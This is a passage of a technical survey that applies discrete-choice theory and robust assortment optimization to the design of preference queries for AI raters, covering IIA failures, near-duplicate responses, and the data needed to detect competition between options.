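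But the system must have the right model, because otherwise its recommendation after an answer can be worse than the product the user picked. In the laptop example, suppose the system's model leaves out generalists. A generalist asked to choose between C and D picks C, which is worth 8 to them. The system infers that this user is an editor and recommends A, which is worth 5 to them. Asking is then no longer guaranteed to be worth at least as much as offering, so the proof fails at its first inequality.

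A developer who assumes a logit also has to decide what its random terms mean. Viappiani and Boutilier treat them as mistakes. If they are instead real differences in taste, the expected utility of a rater's favourite response on a menu $S$ is, up to a constant, $\ln\sum_{i\in S}e^{r_i}$. Adding an exact copy of the response on a one-response menu would then seem to raise the menu's value by $\ln 2\approx0.69$, although the rater gains nothing. So the logit's error with near-duplicates can distort the choice of what to offer as well as what to ask about. Viappiani and Boutilier leave extensions of the logit that group similar options to future work.

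## What does robust assortment optimization protect against?

Robust assortment optimization protects a seller only against errors covered by the set of choice models the seller treats as plausible. In some versions, that set contains only logit models, which protects against wrong parameter values but not against a failure of IIA. A developer who wants to use one of these methods to handle near-duplicate responses should therefore first check which models its set contains.

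Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of plausible models, and let $R_P(S)$ be the expected revenue from assortment $S$ if customers follow model $P$. The seller solves

$$\max_S\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}R_P(S).$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case revenue of $S$ over the models in $\mathcal U$. The worst-case model may differ from one assortment to another. If $\mathcal U$ contains only one fitted model, the robust problem is the ordinary assortment problem.

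Suppose two products cost 10 and 6, and each sells to half the customers when offered alone. A logit fitted to those sales gives both an attractiveness of 1 and predicts that the pair would earn 5.33 per customer, compared with 5 for the product at 10 alone. But if the products are near-duplicates, so that the same half of the customers want either one and split evenly between them, the pair earns only 4, and the seller should offer the product at 10 alone.

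### Ranges for the logit's parameters

The simplest set contains logits with different parameters. If the attractiveness of product $i$ could be anything from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the worst-case revenue of $S$ is

$$\min_{l_i\le v_i\le u_i}\frac{\sum_{i\in S}p_iv_i}{1+\sum_{i\in S}v_i}.$$

Rusmevichientong and Topaloglu studied sets of logit parameters in 2012. They proved that offering every product priced above some cutoff is still optimal if the seller can offer any number of products, as Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Assortment Optimization from Observational Data*.

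When each product's attractiveness has its own range, the seller can find the robust assortment by solving the ordinary problem with every attractiveness at its lowest value. Let $R^*$ be the best revenue at those values. The seller can earn $R^*$ by offering only products priced above $R^*$, and making those products more attractive can't push revenue below $R^*$. No other assortment can guarantee more, because it earns at most $R^*$ at the lowest values.

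Suppose each attractiveness in the example lies between 0.25 and 1.75. Offering only the product priced at 10 then gives a worst-case revenue of 2, and offering the pair gives 2.67. Adding a third product priced at 3, with the same range, raises the worst case by 2%, to 2.71. The robust assortment is larger here because planning for the worst case lowers the price cutoff. But if all three products have an attractiveness of 1, adding the third cuts revenue by 11%, from 5.33 to 4.75.

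Every model in this set satisfies IIA, so the seller offers the pair even when the products are near-duplicates. The guarantee of 2.67 still holds, but only because the range is wide enough to include an attractiveness of 0.5, which happens to give the pair's true shares. As more sales data on the single products narrows the range around 1, the guarantee for the pair approaches 5.33, even though the pair earns only 4.

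### A distance around the fitted model

Lu and colleagues instead let the choice probabilities move away from a fitted logit $P$. The worst-case revenue of $S$ is

$$\min_{Q}\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,Q(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid S)\big)\le\rho(S),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence used earlier for best-fitting values, and the radius $\rho(S)$ limits how far the probabilities can move. The worst probabilities have a simple form: multiply each $P(i\mid S)$ by $e^{-p_i/\lambda}$ and rescale, with $\lambda$ chosen to use up the allowed distance. This moves customers from expensive products towards cheap ones and towards buying nothing.

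With a radius of 0.1, the predicted shares for the pair change from a third each to 18% for the product priced at 10, 28% for the product priced at 6 and 54% for no purchase. Revenue from offering the pair falls from 5.33 to 3.49, and revenue from offering only the product priced at 10 falls from 5 to 2.80.

If the radius is the same for every assortment, the probabilities for one assortment can move independently of those for another, so they need not satisfy IIA. The near-duplicates' true shares are only 0.06 from the logit's prediction, so the guarantee of 3.49 covers them. But the seller still offers the pair and earns 4 instead of 5. The method allows the same distance for the product at 10 when it is offered alone, although the seller has already seen how well it sells.

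Lu and colleagues also study a radius that varies. They change the attractiveness weights of all the options once, within a distance $\rho_0$, and derive the probabilities for every assortment from the new weights. This keeps the logit and therefore IIA. It is equivalent to using the radius

$$\rho(S)=-\ln\!\Big(1-(1-e^{-\rho_0})\frac{V}{V_S}\Big),$$

where $V$ is the total attractiveness of all products and of buying nothing, and $V_S$ is the total for $S$ and buying nothing. With $\rho_0=0.1$, the radius is 0.10 for the pair and 0.15 for either product alone, so this version tends to favour larger assortments.

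To estimate the logit, both versions use rank-breaking with lower confidence limits, like the earlier method for old sales records. They likewise need enough data on each product in the best robust assortment, but not on the products together. If assortments can hold at most $K$ products, the shortfall in worst-case revenue shrinks like

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of times the seller offered the least-offered product in that assortment. When all prices are equal, the shortfall shrinks like $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. Lu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The varying radius also requires the seller to know the total attractiveness of all products.

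These proofs assume that past customers chose according to a logit model. The constant radius therefore protects against IIA violations by future customers, but not against past violations that have distorted the fitted model.

### Every ranking that fits past sales

A seller can also avoid fitting a logit at all. In *A New Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*, Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009) consider every ranking-based model that reproduces the recorded sales. Let $w(\sigma)$ be the share of customers with ranking $\sigma$. The worst-case revenue of $S$ is

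$$\min_{w}\sum_{i\in S}p_i\sum_{\sigma:\,i\text{ ranks first in }S}w(\sigma),$$

where the shares $w$ must match the recorded sales of every past assortment.

In the example, the seller can't tell from sales of each product alone whether the same customers want both. If they do, and all prefer the product priced at 6, the pair earns 3. If different customers want each product, the pair earns 8. The product priced at 10 is certain to earn 5 on its own, so the seller offers only that product, which is the right decision when the two are near-duplicates.

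The models in the set, like all ranking-based models, can represent failures of IIA that come from differences in taste, but not decoy effects. *The Value of Robust Assortment Optimization Under Ranking-based Choice Models* (Sturt, 2021) lets the predicted shares differ slightly from the recorded ones, which allows for noise and for sales that no ranking-based model fits exactly.

Farias and colleagues tested the idea on sales simulated from a nested logit based on Amazon's DVD sales. Using worst-case revenue to choose what to offer led to optimal assortments, which were much better than those found by fitting an ordinary logit to the same sales. But their method could only compute worst-case revenue for a given assortment. Sturt developed the first practical algorithms for finding the assortment with the highest worst-case revenue. With two past assortments and 100 products, the search took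 under 30 seconds.

### When past assortments were all price-ordered

Suppose a seller has tried every price cutoff and knows the resulting sales exactly. Sturt proved that no new assortment can then have a higher worst-case revenue than the best one already tried.

The proof starts from a more general rule. At least one best robust assortment includes, for each product $c$ in it, every more expensive product $d$, unless the seller once offered $c$ without $d$. Suppose that every past assortment with $c$ also had $d$. Adding $d$ to an assortment that contains $c$ could reduce revenue if a customer switched to $d$ from something more expensive. But whenever that customer passed over $c$ for another product, they either chose $d$ or passed over $d$ for that same product. So if past sales allow the customer to choose $d$ from the larger assortment, they also allow the customer to choose $c$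 from the smaller one. The smaller assortment's worst case already accounts for that cheaper sale, so adding $d$ cannot lower the worst case.

If all past assortments were price-ordered, every product always appeared with all the more expensive ones. The rule then leaves only price-ordered assortments to choose from, and the seller has already tried them all.

The earlier example with airline tickets at \$410, \$110 and \$60 shows what this can cost. The best assortment was the \$410 and \$60 tickets, which earn \$235 per customer. Past sales show that the customers who would pay \$410 switch to the \$110 ticket when it is offered, but not whether they would also switch to the \$60 one. If they would, offering both the \$410 and \$60 tickets would earn only \$60 per customer. A robust seller therefore keeps offering the \$410 ticket alone and earns \$205.

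Robust optimization can't make up for information that the data lack. This is a practical problem because price-ordered assortments are optimal under the logit, and Sturt notes that firms use them widely. The airline would have to run a new experiment to find out whether the \$410 and \$60 tickets sell well together.

Other past data can be more useful. In 1,000 random problems with ten products, Sturt gave the seller sales data from just two assortments, which were not necessarily price-ordered. In some of these problems, a new assortment earned more than both past ones under every ranking-based model that fit the data.

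### A few customers who choose arbitrarily

Most customers may follow a logit while a few do something else entirely. Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, study a seller who learns while selling to such a population. Customer $t$ chooses product $i$ from assortment $S_t$ with probability

$$(1-\phi_t)\,P(i\mid S_t)+\phi_t\,Q_t(i),$$

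where $P$ is a logit, $\phi_t$ is 1 for an outlier and 0 for a typical customer, and $Q_t$ can be any distribution over the available choices. An imagined adversary decides when outliers arrive and what they choose, after seeing everything that has happened so far. The seller's revenue is compared with what the best assortment for typical customers would earn.

The uncertainty here is about which sales records to trust. Suppose typical customers buy a product 1% of the time, but 20 of the 1,000 customers who see it are outliers who all buy it. The seller records about 30 sales and estimates a purchase rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9% to 4.1%. The true rate for typical customers, 1%, is well below that interval. If the share of outliers stayed the same, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

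Chen and colleagues explain that two standard learning methods fail because they treat every purchase as evidence about typical customers, so a few outliers can make an unpopular product look popular. One method uses upper confidence limits, as MNL-bandit does. The other, Thompson sampling, draws plausible parameters at random and offers the assortment that is best under those parameters.

The method still assumes that typical customers satisfy IIA, so it isn't designed for near-duplicates. To describe the near-duplicates in the example as a logit with outliers, the seller would have to count a quarter of all customers as outliers who refuse to buy when both products are offered.

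### Assortments with few past sales

Even with the right kind of model, a seller can overestimate the revenue from an assortment that few customers have seen. Suppose two products sell for 10 each. The first sold to 500 of 1,000 customers and the second to 6 of 10. The second earned more per customer, 6 compared with 5. But the 95% interval for its average revenue starts at about 3, while the first product's starts at 4.7, so a cautious seller offers the first.

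*PASTA* (2023) applies this idea, called pessimism, to assortments under the logit. Let $\hat L(P)$ be the average of $-\ln P$ over the recorded choices, and let $\hat P$ be the best-fitting model in a chosen family $\mathcal F$. The set of plausible models is

$$\mathcal U=\big\{P\in\mathcal F:\hat L(P)-\hat L(\hat P)\le\alpha\big\}.$$

The method then picks the assortment with the highest worst-case revenue over this set. As sales accumulate, the seller can use a smaller $\alpha$. But Lu and colleagues keep their radius the same however much data the seller has, because it allows for future changes in customers' behaviour.

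Pessimism needs much less data than an ordinary fit would. Let $R(S)$ be true revenue, $W(S)$ worst-case revenue, $S^*$ the best assortment and $\hat S$ the one the method picks. If $\mathcal U$ contains the true model, then

$$R(S^*)-R(\hat S)\;\le\;R(S^*)-W(\hat S)\;\le\;R(S^*)-W(S^*).$$

The first step holds because worst-case revenue cannot exceed true revenue, and the second because $\hat S$ has the highest worst-case revenue. The loss therefore depends only on how precisely the data determine the best assortment's revenue, so poor estimates for other assortments do not increase it.

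*PASTA* (Dong, Mo and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of that work, proves that the loss shrinks like $\sqrt{D/(n\pi)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the effective number of parameters, $n$ is the number of recorded choices, and $\pi$ is the share of records that show the best assortment. It also extends the method to nested logits and to mixed logits with a fixed number of types.

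Robust assortment optimization can protect against failures of IIA only if the chosen family of choice models allows them. The logit family doesn't, because every logit model satisfies IIA. With a mixed or nested logit, the set of plausible models can include ones that account for near-duplicate responses, but the proofs assume that the true model belongs to the chosen family.

Dong and colleagues give an example with two products priced at 1 and 0.2, each of which sells to half the customers when offered alone. Two mixed logits fit these sales perfectly, but one predicts that the pair would earn 0.40 and the other predicts 0.55. The more expensive product alone earns 0.50. More data on single-product sales would not show which assortment is better, so the pessimistic choice is to offer the more expensive product alone. If the pair is actually best, the method misses it, because the guarantee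 requires the best assortment to appear in the data.

Pessimism can also raise actual revenue. In simulations with 40 products and assortments of up to eight, the 2023 method lost less than a quarter as much revenue as optimising under the fitted logit. However, the conditions favoured the method, because customers followed a logit and 90% of the records showed the best assortment. The advantage remained when that share fell to 10%, but with about 100 million possible assortments, random selection would show the best one far less often than that.

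### What caution costs

One objection is that sellers shouldn't plan for the worst case, because it may be very unlikely. The example with products at 10 and 6 illustrates the arguments for and against doing so. In the table, the seller has ample sales data for each product offered alone but none for the two offered together.

| Set of plausible models | Must satisfy IIA? | Seller offers | Revenue if near-duplicates | Revenue if the logit is right |
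|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted logit only | Yes | Both | 4 | 5.33 |
| Logits with attractiveness from 0.25 to 1.75 | Yes | Both | 4 | 5.33 |
| Within 0.1 of the fitted logit, constant radius | No | Both | 4 | 5.33 |
| Logit with a few outliers | Yes, for typical customers | Both | 4 | 5.33 |
| Pessimism with the logit | Yes | Both | 4 | 5.33 |
| Pessimism with a two-type mixed logit | No | Only the product at 10 | 5 | 5 |
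| All rankings that fit past sales | No | Only the product at 10 | 5 | 5 |

Offering only the product priced at 10 lowers revenue by 6% if the logit is right and raises it by 25% if the products are near-duplicates. The constant-radius case shows that allowing IIA to fail isn't enough to get this protection.

Sturt generated 1,000 random problems with four products, in which the seller had already tried offering all products above each price cutoff. For each problem, Sturt randomly picked a ranking-based model that fit the sales and found the best assortment under it. In 137 problems, this assortment was new and could earn less than the best past one. On average in these 137 problems, the new assortment could earn 6.6% more than the best past one in the best case and 21.7% less in the worst case. The possible loss was larger than the possible gain in 135 of them.

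These figures are a good reason not to trust a model just because it fits past sales. They don't show that switching loses money on average, because they give the extremes but not how likely each outcome is. Sturt doesn't report what the new assortments earned under the model that generated the sales.

Other simulations suggest that a seller who cautiously stays with the best past assortment can give up little revenue. In ten problems with ten products and price-ordered past assortments, the best past assortment earned within 10% of the most that any assortment could have earned.

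The evidence from Lu and colleagues is harder to interpret. They simulated 50 products and 20,000 past choices, then changed customers' preferences at random. In extreme cases, the robust assortment earned up to 25% more than the ordinary one. But they chose the best radius after each change, and the options included zero, which gives the ordinary assortment, so the robust method could never do worse. Customers still followed a logit model after each change, so the experiment didn't test what happens when IIA fails.

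A seller who finds the worst case too strict can limit the possible loss instead. Sturt proposes choosing the assortment with the highest best-case revenue among those whose worst-case revenue is at least some amount $\theta$:

$$\max_S\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}R_P(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{P\in\mathcal U}R_P(S)\ge\theta.$$

In the airline example, the seller would try the \$410 and \$60 tickets together only if $\theta$ were \$60 or less. Accepting so low a $\theta$ is a large risk for a possible gain of \$30. The trade-off was often better in Sturt's simulations. In nine of the ten problems with price-ordered past assortments, the method found a new assortment that could lose at most 12%. In ten problems with 15 products and a more realistic mix of ten past assortments, it found possible gains of 20% to 60% with possible losses of 1% to 10%. In three of those ten, some new assortment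 was certain to earn more than any past one if customers followed a ranking-based model.

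## Which menus reveal how options compete?

A developer who wants to learn how responses compete needs menus of three or more, some with a suspected near-duplicate and some without it. Pairs usually can't provide this information, however many the developer collects. The robust sellers were limited in the same way, because they had tested two products separately and couldn't tell whether the same customers wanted both.

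### What pairs leave out

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study the correlated probit. In this choice model, the values that a random rater places on the options follow a joint normal distribution, and near-duplicates have highly correlated values. If option $i$ has average value $\mu_i$, then

$$P(i\mid\{i,j\})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

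where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. For given variances, a higher correlation makes $s_{ij}$ smaller.

A pair's win rate therefore determines only the ratio of the gap in average value to the standard deviation of the difference in value. A 69% win rate could mean a gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Ten responses give 45 pairwise results, but the model has 53 unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same results for every pair.

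The problem is easiest to see when all the averages are equal. Suppose responses A, B and C also have equal variances, and C's value is independent of A's and B's.

| Correlation between A and B | C's share against A or B alone | C's share against both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits the pairs in every row perfectly, so no test on pairs could detect the correlation. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had to label related models before they could estimate correlations from Arena's pairs.

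### What a third option adds

With three options, the probit has four unknowns. The three pairs supply three numbers and the picks from the full menu supply two more, which is enough. The proof that these numbers determine the model has four steps:

1. Find the share of raters with each of the six possible rankings. A rater who prefers B to C, but doesn't pick B from all three, must rank A first. So the share with the ranking A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B from the full menu.
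2. Plot each rater as a point in a plane. Two dimensions are enough because choices depend only on differences between the three values. Three lines mark ties between two options and cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
3. Stretch the plane until the cloud of raters is round. The pairwise results then give each line's distance from the centre of the cloud, and the ranking shares give the angles between the lines.
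4. Recover the averages and correlations from these distances and angles. With more options, do this for many triples and match them through the pairs they share.

The first step assumes that raters' tastes stay the same when the menu grows. A decoy effect would make the subtraction wrong.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method that uses full rankings of three options. It needs on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of options and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in each average and covariance. No method can do much better, because every pair of options has to appear together about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. With 100 responses, showing every pair together even once takes at least 1,650 different triples.

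The upper bound also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the share of the rarest ranking in any triple. Even if all six rankings are equally common, this factor is about $5\times10^{18}$. The bound shows how the amount of data required grows, but it is useless for planning a study.

In the experiments, the models predicted which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. The table shows the median accuracy.

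| Data | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to choices from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, varied averages and correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

On the real data, choices from menus of three mostly undid the harm from fitting a rich model to pairs. They gave little or no improvement over the logit, because some items were more popular than others, which the logit already captures. A developer who collects only pairs may therefore do better with the logit.

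Correlations can still matter for choosing a set. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the fitted models to select two kinds of sushi to offer. The logit selected two kinds of tuna. The probit fitted to choices from three options replaced one tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who like tuna less. More people then found their favourite among the two.

### Withdrawing options to find their substitutes

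A seller can learn how its products compete by withdrawing some and seeing which others gain sales. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (Yu, Ma and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a shop that sells milk, boba and two juices.

| Assortment | Popular juice | Other juice | Milk | Boba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Juices only | 240 | 120 | – | – |
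| All but the popular juice | – | 200 | 120 | 120 |

A product's boost factor is its share of choices in the experimental assortment divided by its share when everything is on offer. When the menu omits milk and boba, both juices have a boost factor of 1.2, so neither is an especially close substitute for the missing drinks. When the menu omits the popular juice, the other juice has a boost factor of 2, while milk and boba have only 1.2, so the two juices are close substitutes.

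Under a logit, all the boost factors in an assortment would be equal, because the odds between two products don't depend on what else is offered. The ratio of two boost factors is the factor by which those products' odds change. Here the odds of the other juice against milk rise from 1:1 to 1.67:1, a shift of 0.51 in log-odds.

These three days of sales can't show whether milk and boba are substitutes, because the shop always offered or withdrew them together. To avoid this problem, a shop has to offer every product at least once without each of the others. Yu and colleagues do this by giving each product its own binary code. Each digit defines two assortments, one of the products with a 1 in that position and one of the products with a 0.

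| Digit | Products with a 1 | Products with a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| Second | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 000, 001, 100, 101 |
| Third | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 000, 010, 100, 110 |

Any two products have codes that differ in at least one digit, so each of the two assortments for that digit includes one of the products and leaves out the other. Eight products need six experimental assortments plus a control that offers everything. A hundred products need only 14 plus the control.

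If customers follow a nested logit, the boost factors reveal the groups. Withdrawing part of a group multiplies the boost factor of each remaining member by

$$\left(\frac{\text{total attractiveness of the group}}{\text{attractiveness of the members still on offer}}\right)^{1-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the parameter from the bus example. For two equally attractive products, this multiplier is $2^{1-\tau}$, which ranges from 1 for unrelated products to 2 for interchangeable ones. Products in the same group always get the same multiplier. If a product's boost factor is no higher than that of buying nothing, its whole group is still on offer.

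Yu and colleagues prove that these comparisons recover every group, and that no method can do so with substantially fewer assortments. A more elaborate version works when choosers have to pick something, as raters usually do. The proof assumes that no two partly withdrawn groups have the same boost factor. The method also needs enough observed choices to tell equal boost factors from unequal ones.

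### When random assortments do better

The binary design also helped when the fitted model was wrong, although random assortments sometimes did better. Yu and colleagues simulated ten products and customers who followed a ranking-based model, fitted other choice models to the data, and measured the error in predicted shares over all possible assortments. When each design used nine assortments, the binary design had up to 5.5% less error than random selection. The advantage was generally largest with the smaller samples of 300 and 750 choices.

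With 3,000 or 6,000 choices, the binary design did worse than one that used 300 or 600 different random assortments. Showing every customer a new random assortment generally worked best in these misspecified cases. The gap was particularly large for flexible models with many parameters, which nine assortments aren't enough to determine.

When the fitted model was correct, however, the binary design did better. In simulations with 16 products and customers who followed a Markov chain model, it had up to 16.9% less error than the same number of random assortments, and it even beat showing every customer a new random assortment. Yu and colleagues suggest that varying the assortments at random may limit the damage from a wrong model. Developers who doubt their choice model therefore have a reason to use many different menus, and software can change the menu with every query.

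An earlier method finds the groups in a nested logit from assortments of two or three products. In simulations with 16 products and no option to leave without buying, the binary design with its own algorithm had up to 46% less error than this method. The earlier method's algorithm also worked much better with data from the binary design, which suggests that the small assortments were part of the problem. Choices from three can therefore be enough in principle but still be an inefficient way to learn about many options.

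### The experiment at Dream11

Yu and colleagues tested their design on about 70 million users of Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, over 21 days in 2025. Half the users saw every type of contest. The researchers split the other half into 14 groups and used seven-digit codes for 72 contest types to choose about half of those types for each group. Managers checked every assortment by hand, which would have been impractical with hundreds of them.

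A nested logit with groups learned from the experiment predicted later choices consistently better than an ordinary logit, and generally better than a nested logit whose groups came from clustering the contests by features such as entry fee and number of entrants. As data accumulated, however, each assortment's past shares became the most accurate predictor. The test included only the 15 assortments that users had already seen, and past shares can't predict choices from a new assortment.

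Some of the groups would have been hard to guess. One contained two contests with very different fees and prizes, but in both, half the entrants won and the prizes returned 83% of the fees. Another contained several winner-take-all contests with different fees. This supports the earlier worry about using text embeddings to find near-duplicates, because options can appeal to the same people without looking alike.

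Learned groups don't always help. On 5,000 commuting choices in San Francisco, a nested logit with learned groups predicted no better than the ordinary logit, and a Markov chain model predicted much better than either.

### Rankings that no menu can separate

Withdrawing one option also shows where its supporters go. When the shop withdrew the popular juice, 200 customers had to choose again. The other juice gained 100 buyers, milk and boba gained 20 each, and 60 people bought nothing. In a ranking-based model,

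$$P(z\mid\text{all except }a)-P(z\mid\text{all})$$

is the share of choosers who rank $a$ first and $z$ second. Susan, Golrezaei and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, extend this idea to longer parts of the ranking.

They first prove that some differences between populations never show up in single picks. Suppose half the raters in one population rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Both populations produce the same shares on every menu. No menu can reveal whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, because nobody picks C or D when A or B is available.

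A developer could find out by asking the same rater two questions. This would help personalise a model, but it isn't needed to predict how the population will choose from a menu.

Susan and colleagues therefore learn only what affects the shares. For each set of options $A$ and each other option $z$, they estimate the share of choosers who rank everything in $A$ first, in any order, and $z$ next. Call this share $e(A,z)$. The probability that someone picks $z$ from $S$ is then

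$$P(z\mid S)=\sum_{A:\,A\cap S=\varnothing}e(A,z),$$

because a chooser takes $z$ when everything they rank above it is missing from $S$.

The active method starts by offering every option, which shows how many people rank each one first. It then withdraws the common first choices to find the second choices, and continues down the rankings, dropping rare sets to save queries. A simple version of the calculation repeatedly subtracts earlier estimates, so errors can grow exponentially. Susan and colleagues avoid this by combining a smaller selection of assortments, adding or subtracting each estimated share only once.

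They tested the method on simulated customers with eight products and five common rankings, capping each estimation step at 10,000 choices. For comparison, they applied the earlier ranking-based method of Farias and colleagues to two fixed datasets. The results below are for the top five positions, with 0.1% of customers following rare rankings.

| Data | Different assortments | Largest error in a set's share | Missing or false sets |
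|---|---|---|---|
| Active | At most 20 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Fixed, three products missing | 56 | 0.34 | 41% |
| Fixed, pairs | 28 | 0.40 | 45% |

On data from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, the active method had 10% missing or false sets among the top five, compared with 86% for the earlier method. Their largest errors in a set's share were much closer, at 0.077 and 0.095 respectively. The methods used different calculations as well as different data, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to active selection.

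### When a few experiments are enough

A seller may only need to know which products to offer, and this can take far less data than learning a full choice model. *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni, 2026) studies a seller who knows the products' prices but nothing about how attractive they are. It assumes customers follow a logit model and looks for the smallest loss the seller can guarantee relative to the best assortment.

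With three products priced at 10, 6 and 3, their results give the following guarantees.

| Experiment | Largest possible loss per customer |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One customer sees the product at 10 | 3 |
| Any number of customers see one assortment | At least 3 |
| Many customers see each of two assortments | Close to 0 |

Without an experiment, the seller should offer the products priced at 10 and 6. If the seller can experiment with one customer, it should show that customer only the product priced at 10. If the customer buys, the seller should keep offering that product alone. Otherwise, it should add the product priced at 6. Experimenting with more customers can't improve the guarantee unless the seller also tests a second assortment.

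In general, suppose the seller tests $d$ different assortments, and we divide the prices and zero, in order, into $d+2$ consecutive groups so that the widest group is as narrow as possible. With many customers, the best guaranteed limit on the seller's loss is the width of that widest group, which is never more than $1/(d+2)$ of the highest price. To bring the loss close to zero with $n$ products, the seller needs to test at least $n-1$ assortments.

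If an experiment offers every product at once, a cheap one could attract almost every purchase, leaving little evidence of demand for the others. The experiments that work therefore test each product, except the cheapest, in a menu with no cheaper ones.

In the example, the seller can meet this condition by testing the products at 10 and 6 separately, or by testing the product at 10 and then both together. The two plans are equally good in the limit if customers follow a logit, but not if the products are the near-duplicates from the earlier example. In that case, a seller who tested them separately would wrongly offer both, while one who tested them together would see the lower revenue and offer only the product at 10.

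Query selection methods that assume a logit have a similar limitation. D-optimal design does not score a menu higher for revealing competition, because under a logit there is none to reveal. Adding a copy of a response can even lower a menu's calculated information, although a developer needs such a menu to test for near-duplicates.

### How many judgments it takes to detect competition

The earlier test on model judges compared the odds of two responses, $T$ and $S_1$, on menus of three with and without a near-duplicate of $S_1$. If raters choose all three responses equally often, the estimated log-odds from $m$ judgments have a variance of about $3/m+3/m=6/m$. The difference between the two menu types has a variance of $12/m$. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$, each menu type needs about

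$$m\approx\frac{12\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{94}{\delta^2}$$

judgments. This is an approximation that treats every judgment as independent.

| Shift in log-odds | Where a shift of this size arises | Judgments per menu type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Average for model judges, pooled over prompts | 9,400 |
| 0.19 | Nested logit with $\tau=0.73$ | 2,700 |
| 0.37 | Paraphrased label in the test of Jev | 690 |
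| $\ln2\approx0.69$ | Perfect duplicate | 200 |

A developer can therefore detect a perfect duplicate with about 400 judgments in total, but needs nearly 19,000 to detect the average shift that Bakshi and colleagues measured. Halving the shift quadruples the number of judgments needed. With 1,000 judgments per menu type, the test would detect a shift of 0.10 only about 15% of the time, so finding no significant shift would be weak evidence for IIA. Larger menus need more judgments to detect the same shift, because raters pick $T$ or $S_1$ less often.

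When Luce proposed testing IIA, he roughly estimated that comparing a pair with a menu of three would take thousands of choices. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) recount this in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, then ask how many choices it takes to test IIA on a whole collection of menus.

Testing every possible menu quickly becomes hopeless. IIA fails if even one option's share on one menu is wrong, so the number of ways it can fail grows with the number of menus. Seshadri and Ugander prove that any test that works in the worst case needs a sample of at least the order of

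$$\frac{\sqrt{n2^n}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

for all menus of $n$ options. Here $\delta$ is the distance between the true choice shares and the nearest logit, not a shift in log-odds. For pairs alone, the lower bound is of the order of $n/\delta^2$. Going from 10 to 20 responses multiplies the first bound by about 23 and only doubles the second.

Pairs are a poor substitute for larger menus, even though the bound for pairs is smaller, because the equal-averages example would pass any test on pairs and still violate IIA on a menu of three. The bounds assume no knowledge of where IIA might fail, so a developer can collect less data by choosing a few suspected near-duplicates in advance and testing only the menus that matter for them.

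Standard econometric tests of IIA are unreliable. Many fit a logit with and without one option and check whether the parameters change. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which these tests often rejected IIA for data generated by a logit, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it for data generated by other models.

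## Which of these methods work for queries to raters?

Of the methods used in revenue management, the experimental ones transfer best to rater queries: withdrawing an option to see which others raters choose more often, showing some menus at random, and recording the probability of showing each menu. Methods for finding a profitable assortment are poorly suited to these queries because a rater's choice earns the developer no revenue.

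### Selling and rating compared

*Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning: Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) describes a typical selling problem. Customers received a coupon and saw six products they could use it on. Alibaba wanted to show the six that would bring in the most revenue. A developer's problem differs from this in almost every respect.

| | Selling | Rating |
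|---|---|---|
| Objective | Revenue | A good final choice of response, or an accurate reward model |
| Prices | One per product, known | None |
| Choosing nothing | Common | Rare, though some interfaces accept a tie |
| Same items again? | Yes, for many customers | Often not |
| Menu size | Six on Alibaba, about 36 at Dream11 | Usually two, up to four in PRISM |
| Reading effort | A name, a picture, a price | Every response in full |
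| Cost of a poor menu | The seller loses sales at once | The developer pays for a useless answer, and users may later get a worse model |

The last row changes what a good method should do. Learning methods for sellers limit experiments with poor assortments, but a developer can freely ask raters about responses that nobody would want to publish.

Methods that count how often raters pick each item need the same items to appear in multiple queries. If a language model writes new responses for every query, these methods have only one observation per item. To use them, a developer has to keep a fixed pool of responses for each prompt or group similar responses, as Procaccia and colleagues suggested.

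| Method from earlier sections | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price cutoffs | Unusable | There are no prices |
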